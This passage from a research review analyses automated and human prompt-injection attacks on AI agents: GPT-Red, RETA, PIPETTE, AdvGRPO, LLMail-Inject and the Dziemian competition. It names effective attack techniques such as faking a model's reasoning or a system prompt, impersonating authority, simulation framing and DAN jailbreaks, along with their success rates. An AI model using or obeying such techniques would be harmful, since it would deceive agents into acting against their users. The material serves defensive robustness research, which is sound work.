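In preliminary experiments with only one defender, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. They also report that collapse was more likely when only the attacker trained. These observations are consistent with Tava's finding that a learning defender isn't enough, and come from much larger models. They are hard to weigh, though, because Wallace and colleagues don't say how many runs collapsed or what they counted as narrow, and they give no coverage figures.

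### Nine frozen defenders

Wallace and colleagues report that training against many defenders reduced the problem, especially when the defenders were robust to different kinds of attack. As a demonstration, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed weights. They then tested the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight, and the attacks didn't always work. They conclude that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

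One advantage of using transfer to test diversity is that it doesn't require a list of techniques or an embedding model. If one attack beats Defender A but not B, and another beats B but not A, the attacks must differ in some way that affects whether they succeed against each defender. However, attacks can fail to transfer for several reasons unrelated to technique.

One reason an attack that works against A may fail against B is chance. Suppose every attack has a 50% chance of success against every defender. If GPT-Red finds an attack that works against A and the tester reruns it on B, it would fail half the time, although nothing about it is specific to A. The tester can check for this by also rerunning the attack on A, where it would fail just as often.

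Defenders also differ in overall strength. If a single technique succeeded 60% of the time against a weak defender and 20% against a strong one, attacks found on the weak defender would appear to transfer badly, while attacks found on the strong one would transfer well. Poor transfer is therefore evidence of different weaknesses only when it occurs in both directions. It does in the payoff table, where false authority drops from 60% on A to 10% on B and the fake error message drops from 50% on B to 20% on A.

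Differences in defender strength seem to matter for GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on earlier GPT-5 models, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often.

An attack can also be tailored to a defender without using a new technique. For example, text that imitates one model's private reasoning may fail on a model that reasons in a different style, but it might work if rewritten to match that style. Each version would transfer poorly to the other model, even though both use the same technique.

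Two attacks can also transfer well and still be different. A fake error message and an appeal to urgency could both work against all nine defenders but require different fixes.

The nine-defender experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the early attacker relied on one fixed text that beat every defender, but it doesn't show how many techniques the attacker used. Because the defenders were frozen, the experiment does separate the effect of having several defenders from the effect of having defenders that learn. A similar transfer test on attacks from a single-defender run would have shown how much the extra defenders helped, but Wallace and colleagues don't report one.

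### Whether the defenders differ enough

Training against nine defenders pushes the attacker to vary its attacks only if the defenders have different weaknesses. The earlier models that GPT-Red trained against in the final run all came from OpenAI and probably share much of their training. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also helped train some of them, so those models may have learned to resist the same attacks and remained vulnerable to the same others.

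Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against three related OpenAI models, and nearly all its successful attacks on AgentDojo still claimed authority. Adding models from other companies might not have prevented this, since the attacks also worked on several of those models.

GPT-Red may have found something close to the universal technique that would defeat the purpose of the payoff table. Wallace and colleagues report that attacks imitating the defender's own reasoning work reliably against a wide range of models. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026) says such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. If one technique works that well against most of the population of defenders, the attacker will often return to it during practice runs.

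### Judging the final model

The announcement claims that as defenders improve, they force GPT-Red to discover "stronger and more diverse attacks". There is good evidence that the attacks are stronger. For example, GPT-Red broke 84% of scenarios in a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition. But for diversity, Wallace and colleagues rely on "qualitative inspection". They found strong diversity between attempts, even in the same environment, and could steer the model towards particular strategies with examples or general guidance.

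They also print eight randomly chosen GPT-Red attacks with different goals, including data theft, financial theft and installing a malicious package. At least six of them imitate a more trusted source, such as the model's own reasoning, a system rule or a message from a tool. All six would fall in PIAtlas's structural spoofing class, though under more than one technique. GPT-Red's successful attack on a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office similarly used made-up metadata to pose as a trusted administrator. Eight examples are too few to estimate GPT-Red's range, but they show that attacks with different goals can mostly belong to one class, so apparent variety needs to be checked against labels.

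To build tests for its models, OpenAI also collected attacks from separate training runs whose attackers had specialised in imitating reasoning, overriding system instructions, or writing short prompts with unusual formatting. Another run used ten strong defenders. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether the specialisation was deliberate. They argue elsewhere that a diverse attacker should make many specialised ones unnecessary. Comparing how many techniques GPT-Red and the specialised attackers each use would show how close OpenAI has come to such an attacker.

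### What OpenAI would have to publish

The most useful evidence would be counts of the techniques used in successful attacks, taken from several independent attempts at each scenario. OpenAI could label the attacks using an outside list of techniques, such as PIAtlas, and have people check a sample of the labels. It would need these counts for GPT-Red, for attackers trained against one defender, and for GPT-5.5 with the same practice tool. Comparing them at equal numbers of successes, over several training runs, would show whether training against more defenders added techniques or only kept the ones GPT-5.5 already used.

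For the transfer experiment, OpenAI would have to take the attacks GPT-Red found against each defender and publish their success rate on each of the nine defenders, including new runs on the original one. It would also have to say which models the defenders were and how their training differed. With 100 attacks per defender and ten runs of each attack on each defender, the test would take 81,000 episodes. Including a few defenders from other companies would help show whether the attacks exploit weaknesses particular to OpenAI's models.

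OpenAI could publish the counts and success rates without releasing any working attacks or GPT-Red, which it keeps internal. It could also let an outside evaluator label a random sample of the attacks under a confidentiality agreement.

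## What narrow attacks do to safety claims and trained defences

Developers use automated attacks to measure how robust a model is and to train the next model to resist them. If the attacks cover only a few techniques and nobody has counted how many, a low success rate may only mean that the tests left out the techniques that work. A model trained on the same attacks can remain vulnerable to the omitted techniques.

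### Survival against the worst class

An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a target's robustness depends on its weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best attacker restricted to class *c*. If *S* is the set of classes a developer tested and *C* is the set of all classes, then

min *R*(*c*) over *S* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *C*,

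because adding a class can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose an agent survives social engineering in 90% of scenarios, obfuscation in 85% and structural spoofing in 40%. A developer who tested only social engineering and obfuscation would report a worst case of 85%. Running a million more episodes with those two classes would make the 85% more precise but bring it no closer to 40%.

An attacker that is free to use any technique may do worse in practice than one restricted to a single technique, although in theory it should do at least as well. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reportedly survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. It survived in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker was restricted to turn injection, a form of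 structural spoofing.

The general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios and the one restricted to turn injection broke 64%, so at least 24% fell to the restricted attacker but not to the general one. The general attacker may have neglected turn injection or used up its attempts on weaker techniques. The restricted attacker failed on the other 36% of scenarios, but the general attacker may have broken some of those, so the share that survived both could be anywhere from 0% to 36%.

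### What a low average can hide

A defence can lower the average attack success rate (ASR) without removing many weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis point to ASPIRE's tests of three defences. The PIGuard filter lowered ASR the most but removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

PIGuard is another example of how misleading a test with fixed attacks can be. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on an AgentDojo agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model. (Lipeng He, the lead author, is not the He who led the ASPIRE study.) Five fixed templates succeeded 33.3% of the time without PIGuard and 3.3% with it. Six attackers that could revise their injections averaged 32.1% without it and 33.8%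 with it. PIGuard therefore gave no measurable protection against attackers that adapt, though a developer who ran only the fixed templates would conclude that it stops nine attacks in ten.

Across all the defences He and colleagues tested on this model, the highest ASR averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of that difference probably comes from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 that the researchers had selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. The PIGuard comparison avoids this problem by using the same cases with and without the filter.

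### Training on two templates

He and colleagues also ran a pilot to find out what a defender learns from narrow attacks. They started with a training set of fixed attacks and added attacks generated against Qwen3-4B by RL-Hammer, an attacker that Wen and colleagues had trained. They then took the episodes where the attack had succeeded, corrected them so that the agent ignores the injection, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the corrected versions. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered on two templates already in AgentDojo, ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow.

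| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, unseen InjecAgent template | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| ASR, average over five unseen templates | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| ASR, adaptive genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 44.5% | 40.8% |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The InjecAgent template succeeded in 21 more cases out of 420 after training. If the two runs were independent samples, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The starting figure also comes from the model before any adversarial training, so the pilot doesn't separate the effect of RL-Hammer's attacks from that of the fixed ones.

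Average ASR on the unseen templates fell by more than a third, so narrow training did help. However, RL-Hammer's attacks resembled two of the five "unseen" templates, ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow, though neither was in the original training set. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the undefended model's ASR was 27.4% for ImportantMsgs and 41.9% for ToolKnow. If training had cut both rates to zero, raised InjecAgent's to 30.7% and changed nothing else, the average would have fallen to 20.4%, close to the measured 19.6%. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have come from these two templates.

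The genetic search, which writes its own attacks, also broke fewer cases after the training, 16 of 40 instead of 23. This suggests that the training gave some broader protection, though part of the drop may have come from the agent doing less overall. Without any attack, the trained agent completed 48 of 97 user tasks, down from 60.

Training can be narrow in the channels it covers as well as the techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes early versions of the model trained to recognise injections in tool results. These versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user pasted into the conversation.

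### RETA's strategy dictionary

After the pilot, He and colleagues built RETA, a defence that trains on more varied attacks. Its attacker earns a reward for success and another for using a strategy that the program can't explain in terms of known ones. The program calculates the second reward in five steps:

1. A language model describes how the injection makes the attacker's request look like something the agent should do.
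2. An embedding model turns this description into a vector, *x*.
3. The program finds a few known strategies whose vectors, combined in some proportion, come close to *x*.
4. A judge model reads the descriptions of those strategies and grades from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the injection.
5. The attacker receives (5 − grade)/4, which is 0 if known strategies explain the injection fully and 1 if they hardly explain it.

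In the third step, the known strategies are the columns of a table *V*, which He and colleagues call a dictionary. The program chooses weights *z* to minimise

½‖*x* − *Vz*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|.

The first term measures how far the combination is from *x*. The second adds a penalty for every strategy used, so most of the weights end up at zero. An injection that mixes two known strategies can therefore be explained well by combining them, whereas a method that matches each injection to a single category might treat the mixture as new.

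The program builds the dictionary automatically from descriptions of fixed attacks that worked, by finding a small set of vectors from which it can approximately reconstruct them all. Every 50 training steps, it adds the successful injections that received a grade of 1 or 2 and rebuilds the dictionary. A new strategy therefore earns a high reward only until the next rebuild.

RETA's diversity reward is based on comparing descriptions of strategy instead of attack texts, so the irrelevant questions that RL-Hammer learned to add should earn little. But the reward depends on one model to describe the attack and another to grade it, and RL-Hammer also fooled a judge model. An attacker might learn to include text that the describing model mistakes for a new strategy. Failed attacks also receive the diversity reward, so an attacker can earn it with unusual text that doesn't work.

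### Whether the dictionary improved the defender

He and colleagues ran the attacker with and without the diversity reward and divided each run into five phases of 50 steps. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it on ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. They also measured how well a separate dictionary, built from the pilot's attacks, explained the attacks in each phase.

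| | ASR on ChatInject, first phase | ASR on ChatInject, last phase | Share explained, first phase | Share explained, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without diversity reward | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| With diversity reward | 50% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.66 |

With the reward, the attacks moved away from the pilot's strategies and became better training material. But the run with the reward also started much worse. ChatInject succeeds 46.2% of the time against the undefended model, so the attacks from that run's first phase seem to have given the defender no protection. After five phases, its ASR had fallen only to 20%, which the run without the reward had reached in its first phase.

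The final gap between the runs was five percentage points, which is only two cases if the test used the same 40 vulnerable cases as the adaptive attacks. All four success rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with a test of that size. The opposite trends are more informative than the final gap, although they come from a single pair of runs. A developer would normally train one defender on attacks from every phase, and this experiment doesn't show how much the reward would help with that kind of training.

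The complete RETA defence held the six adaptive attackers to an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.9% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 12.5% for MetaSecAlign, the next-best defence. More varied attacks aren't the only possible cause, because RETA also trains the agent to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. In a separate test, replacing fixed training attacks with RETA's generated ones lowered ASR on the five unseen templates from 26.0% to 4.2%. This test doesn't separate the effect of the trained attacker from that of the diversity reward. The 4.2% and the accompanying task completion rate are also identical to the figures reported for a differently trained model in another table, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

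### More successful attacks, weaker defenders

PIPETTE, by the same team, directly tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often supplies better training data. The team ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 AgentDyn scenarios and trained defenders on each attacker's successful injections. They then tested the defenders on 40 AgentDojo cases with ChatInject and two search-based attackers. The table shows the ASR of the most successful of these three attacks. PIPETTE-Red is the team's own attacker, which uses a version of RETA's dictionary but gives the diversity reward only for successful attacks.

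| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Training scenarios broken | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Successful injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Highest ASR after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Highest ASR after supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Training scenarios broken | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
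| Successful injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Highest ASR after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Highest ASR after supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training scenarios as RL-Hammer and collected two-thirds more injections. But after reinforcement learning, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks failed in 19 of the 40 cases, while the one trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 11. PISmith's attacks also produced the weaker defender in both Llama comparisons, but only by one or two cases. These results are good evidence that a higher attack success rate doesn't guarantee better training data, but not that it generally makes the data worse.

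He and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of new strategies. They built a dictionary from each attacker's successes and measured how well it explained ChatInject's attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off at around 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted downward as its collection grew, even though adding attacks can't remove a strategy. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may dominate the dictionary and crowd out rarer ones. The score therefore seems to depend on how often strategies repeat as well as how many the collection covers.

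Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks produced the strongest defender in all four comparisons. PIPETTE-Red also collected the most injections, so part of its advantage may come from volume. On Qwen3-4B, though, it collected only 16% more injections than PISmith, and PISmith's larger increase over RL-Hammer hadn't reliably improved the defender. The defenders trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks didn't achieve their low ASR by abandoning more tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on these attacks, the Llama agent completed 29.9% of user tasks without an attack, compared with 15.5% after training on RL-Hammer's and 40.2% before any training.

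A test that held the number of attacks constant would be more conclusive. Damianakis and Psounis report that in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a jailbreak study that did this, robustness to unseen attacks improved when the training set covered more skills but stayed the same size.

### AdvGRPO's defender and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose chat attackers relied heavily on fiction, also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender alongside such an attacker. They compared it with defenders from Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam and from AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models with a different algorithm. All three defenders started from the same model. The figures are attack success rates on four benchmarks, so lower is better.

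| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained defender | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO training cut attack success by at least three-quarters on three of the benchmarks but by only 39% on DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of jailbreaks shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow range may explain the smaller drop on DAN. Using a larger attacker lowered attack success by ten percentage points on WildJailbreak but by less than two on DAN, which fits their explanation. But repeated runs of a similar setup varied by five or six points on both benchmarks, so the pattern could be partly chance.

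Self-RedTeam shows that varied attacks aren't enough to produce a robust defender. Its attacker was more varied than one trained alone, but its defender was weaker than AdvGRPO's on all four benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that starting joint training with an untrained attacker tended to produce a weaker defender. Attacks also have to be strong enough for the defender to learn from them. AdvGRPO's attacker may have been stronger than Self-RedTeam's, though narrower.

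### How far GPT-5.6's robustness generalises

The best evidence that training on automated attacks can generalise comes from OpenAI, which used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained some defenders against prompted attackers and others against an attacker that was also being trained. The defenders trained against the learning attacker were more robust on held-out tests, even when the prompted attackers could practise on their target.

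Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding from training. During training, GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% in these held-out tests and reached 89% in one of them. Its resistance therefore extended beyond the attacks and settings it trained on, though many of the held-out attacks still worked.

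Wallace and colleagues then had GPT-Red attack successive OpenAI models in their replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Its success rate fell with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could practise on each model before submitting an attack, so this was a much harder test than replaying old attacks. The test left out the extra protections around OpenAI's deployed products, which would probably lower the rate further.

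GPT-5.6 had not seen the test scenarios before, but it had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the test, so it had already had a chance to learn to resist GPT-Red's usual techniques. The training worked on one technique that GPT-Red favours, imitating the model's own reasoning. When these attacks came in a chat message, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But if GPT-Red rarely uses some other technique, both the training and the test will have largely missed it. In terms of the inequality, the result below 4% covers only the classes of attack that GPT-Red uses.

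Wallace and colleagues also replayed human-written attacks from the competition, and none worked on GPT-5.6. These attacks may include techniques that GPT-Red doesn't use, but people wrote them for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to this one.

Yin and colleagues' attacker, from outside OpenAI, had more success than GPT-Red, succeeding in nearly half of its scenarios against GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the scenarios were different, Yin and colleagues' attacker had trained against Terra, and Terra may be less robust than the version of GPT-5.6 that Wallace and colleagues tested. Running both attackers against the same model in the same scenarios would show how much of GPT-5.6's resistance is specific to GPT-Red.

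## Whether human attackers find what automated ones miss

Human attackers are a useful outside check on an automated attacker because nobody trained them with its reward or gave them its list of techniques. A tester can compare how many scenarios each side breaks, or whether each finds kinds of attack that the other misses. Most published evidence is about the number of scenarios broken.

### GPT-Red and the 2025 competition

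The result most favourable to automation comes from Wallace and colleagues, who used scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. They replaced the human-written attacks with model-written ones and ran these on GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack with no access to the target, its average success rate was about the same as people's. It did much better when it could practise on the target. GPT-Red had the highest average success rate, well above people's.

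The human and automated attackers worked under different conditions. People saw the whole conversation up to the injection point and could read the target's reply before revising an attack. They made about four attempts for every one they submitted for judging. GPT-5.5 had no practice in the first comparison, which makes its matching people more impressive. GPT-Red could also practise, and while training against related OpenAI models it had often seen token probabilities, which participants never saw.

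The human average also includes beginners, and participants divided their effort among 13 models. Some of the human attacks may not have been aimed at GPT-5.1. Of the 2,679 successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues gathered into a benchmark, only 109 came from attempts on that model.

An average success rate can also understate what a group of attackers achieves together. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, participants succeeded in only 8.5% of attempts, but together they broke all 37 of the competition's main scenarios at least once.

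Wallace and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. Success rates alone can't show whether they do. The comparison also covers only the competition's first round, and people's methods may have changed since then. Five more rounds had followed by August 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

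Human attackers and GPT-Red both used at least one of the same techniques, writing text that imitates the target's own reasoning. GPT-Red favours this technique, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the human attacks. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red discovered it independently. That would be a good sign for automated coverage, but outsiders can't easily verify it because OpenAI took part in the competition and received the attacks on its own models.

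### A crowd against one search

People outperformed an automated search in an earlier comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with automated attackers and with more than 500 people. People and an automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person broke every scenario, while the search broke 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

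This compares many people with a single run of the search. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one will succeed 97% of the time, even if they all use the same technique. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would also succeed more often if it were run several times independently, since its results varied a lot between runs.

Individual people did about as well as the search. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search beat the other two.

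The search tried various encodings, languages, document formats and fake system logs. Nasr and colleagues write that "at a glance" they noticed no completely new strategy. They don't give a similar account of the human attacks, so it's unclear why only people broke the remaining 31% of scenarios. The human attackers may have used techniques the search never tried, or used the same techniques more skilfully.

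An attacker's knowledge can also change which techniques it finds. The search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Given full details of MELON, the search quickly found the technique of making its instructions depend on the agent's current task, and its success rate rose to 95%. The human participants didn't know which defences they might face, so a fair comparison of techniques would have to give human and automated attackers the same information.

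### How varied the human attacks were

Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each attack, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They used embeddings to group these into nearly 1,000 clusters, had another model merge the clusters, and checked the result by hand. This left 27 strategies, and each attempt used about four of them. The table lists some of the 27, with shares calculated from the paper's counts.

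| Strategy | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing that the action is justified | 51% | 3.5% |
| Ordering the agent to act silently | 44% | 3.0% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 41% | 3.4% |
| Faking a system prompt | 30% | 3.6% |
| Claiming urgency | 24% | 3.3% |
| Faking the model's reasoning | 5% | 4.3% |
| Framing the task as a simulation, game or fiction | 3% | 3.7% |
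| Switching language | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeal | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Orders to act silently were common partly because the rules of most scenarios required the agent to hide the attack from the user.

These figures imply that impersonating an authority or the user appears in about 44% of human successes, and the most common strategy in only about 56%. By contrast, the trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* claimed authority in more than 99% of its successes on AgentDojo. The two studies used different targets, scenarios and lists of techniques, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The human figures also combine hundreds of people, each of whom might be as repetitive as a trained model.

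Dziemian and colleagues linked successful attacks whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one person, who told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also came from one person each.

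A successful template could also speed up the competition. Successes against two of the models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply at about the time participants discovered templates that worked widely. People reuse attacks that work, much as search loops do. A crowd may still cover more techniques because its members settle on different ones, just as different random seeds led RL-Hammer to different strategies. The effective crowd was much smaller than the 464 participants, though, because the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity.

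The simulation template is the clearest sign that automated attackers neglect a technique. In PIAtlas, it would fall at least partly under scenario framing, a class that AUTOPI's three rivals almost never succeeded with on AgentDojo. In the competition, attempts framed as simulations, games or fiction succeeded slightly more often than the average attempt (3.7% against 3.2%). Fiction may therefore be more useful against agents, at least those built on 2025 models, than the automated results suggest. Alternatively, the target in the automated tests, Qwen3.6-35B, may resist it better than those models do. But AUTOPI's sweep, which had to try scenario framing, had some successes with it on the same target.

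### Clusters in LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of human attacks on a narrower task. Its 839 participants wrote 208,095 distinct attacks to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised email. Many read like ordinary office messages. In one successful attack, a supposed colleague asks for a favour and offers pizza and beer in return.

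Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted the attacks into 500 clusters by the words they contain. The 20 largest clusters held 1,000 to 3,000 attacks each, so none held more than about 1.5% of the total. A second method, which doesn't have to put every attack in a cluster, produced 198 clusters and left 92,615 attacks (45%) unassigned.

They infer that each of the most common strategies accounts for only a small part of the dataset. But the first method, K-means, produces as many clusters as the analyst requests. Clustering by words can also separate two attacks that make the same false claim of authority in different stories. The clusters are good evidence of varied wording, but they don't show how many techniques people used.

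In the second phase of the challenge, Abdelnabi and colleagues blocked close paraphrases of first-phase attacks, so participants had to write new ones. GPT-5.4 later read the successful second-phase attacks in batches of ten and sorted their techniques into 12 families, such as authority spoofing, forged summaries and social pressure. Dziemian and colleagues sorted a different set of attacks into 27 strategies, but both totals depend on how readily the analysts merged similar categories, so the lower count doesn't mean the second-phase attacks were less varied.

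### Human attacks and benchmark templates

Labelling human attacks and benchmark templates with the same taxonomy avoids this problem. Damianakis and Psounis report that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six PIAtlas classes. Structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering were far more common in the attacks people wrote against a live defence in LLMail-Inject than in the benchmark templates.

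The mix of human attacks reflects what people tried more than what worked. Damianakis and Psounis included all the distinct submissions, and only about 2% of those from LLMail-Inject and another competition achieved their goal. The defences also influenced what people tried. LLMail-Inject's participants knew which kind of defence they faced, and disguising the text is an obvious response to a filter that reads it. Top teams often used fake role markers, a form of structural spoofing, and the organisers started removing special tokens in the second phase.

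The finding shows that fixed benchmark templates are too narrow, but not that automated attackers are, since most of the adaptive attackers in the AUTOPI study succeeded with all six classes.

Tests of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, support the same conclusion. Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on existing benchmarks, but human attacks replayed from LLMail-Inject succeeded 32% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' automated search broke the model in 96% of their AgentDojo scenarios, which suggests that exposing its weaknesses doesn't require human attackers.

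### The recovery test

A more direct test would hide the techniques that people found from an automated attacker and count how many it finds by itself:

1. Collect successful human attacks on a fixed set of scenarios and a fixed target.
2. Run the automated attacker on the same scenarios and target with the same information, but without the human attacks or any list based on them.
3. Mix the successful attacks from both sides and have people label their techniques without knowing who wrote them. The labellers can add techniques that the list lacks.
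4. Compare the techniques in equally large samples of successes from each side.

If *H* is the set of techniques in the human sample and *A* is the set in the automated one, then

share recovered = |*A* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|, and techniques added = |*A* \ *H*|.

Suppose human attackers succeed with 20 techniques and the automated attacker succeeds with 15, 12 of which also worked for the humans. The automated attacker then finds 60% of the human techniques, misses eight and adds three.

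To judge whether the automated attacker's 60% is low, the tester needs to know how well people recover each other's techniques. The tester can split the participants into two random groups and measure what share of one group's techniques the other also finds. If that share is 65%, the automated attacker does almost as well as a second group of people would. The data must be split by person, not by attack, because one person's attacks tend to be alike.

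The tester could then name each missed technique and ask the attacker model to write an attack that uses it. If the attack works, the model could use the technique but didn't find it in its search. AUTOPI's sweep suggests that this would happen often, since the same Qwen model succeeded with many more techniques when AUTOPI named them.

Keeping the human techniques hidden from the attacker model is difficult, because language models learn from the web, where people publish attacks. It would be safest to use attacks written after the model's training cutoff, which the competition's later rounds could supply.

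No published study appears to have run this test. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 their 12 families and had it write 500 new attacks, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. This shows that a model can reuse human techniques once it has them, but not that it would find them unaided. AUTOPI has a similar limitation because it works from a list that already covers many techniques people have used. Wallace and colleagues came closest. They had human and automated attacks for the same scenarios, but compared success rates and didn't label the techniques.

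An outside researcher would have little data for this test. Dziemian and colleagues have published only 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks. All 95 worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models, so they probably underrepresent the strongest human techniques. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full dataset to two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States, and either could run the test with all the successful attacks.
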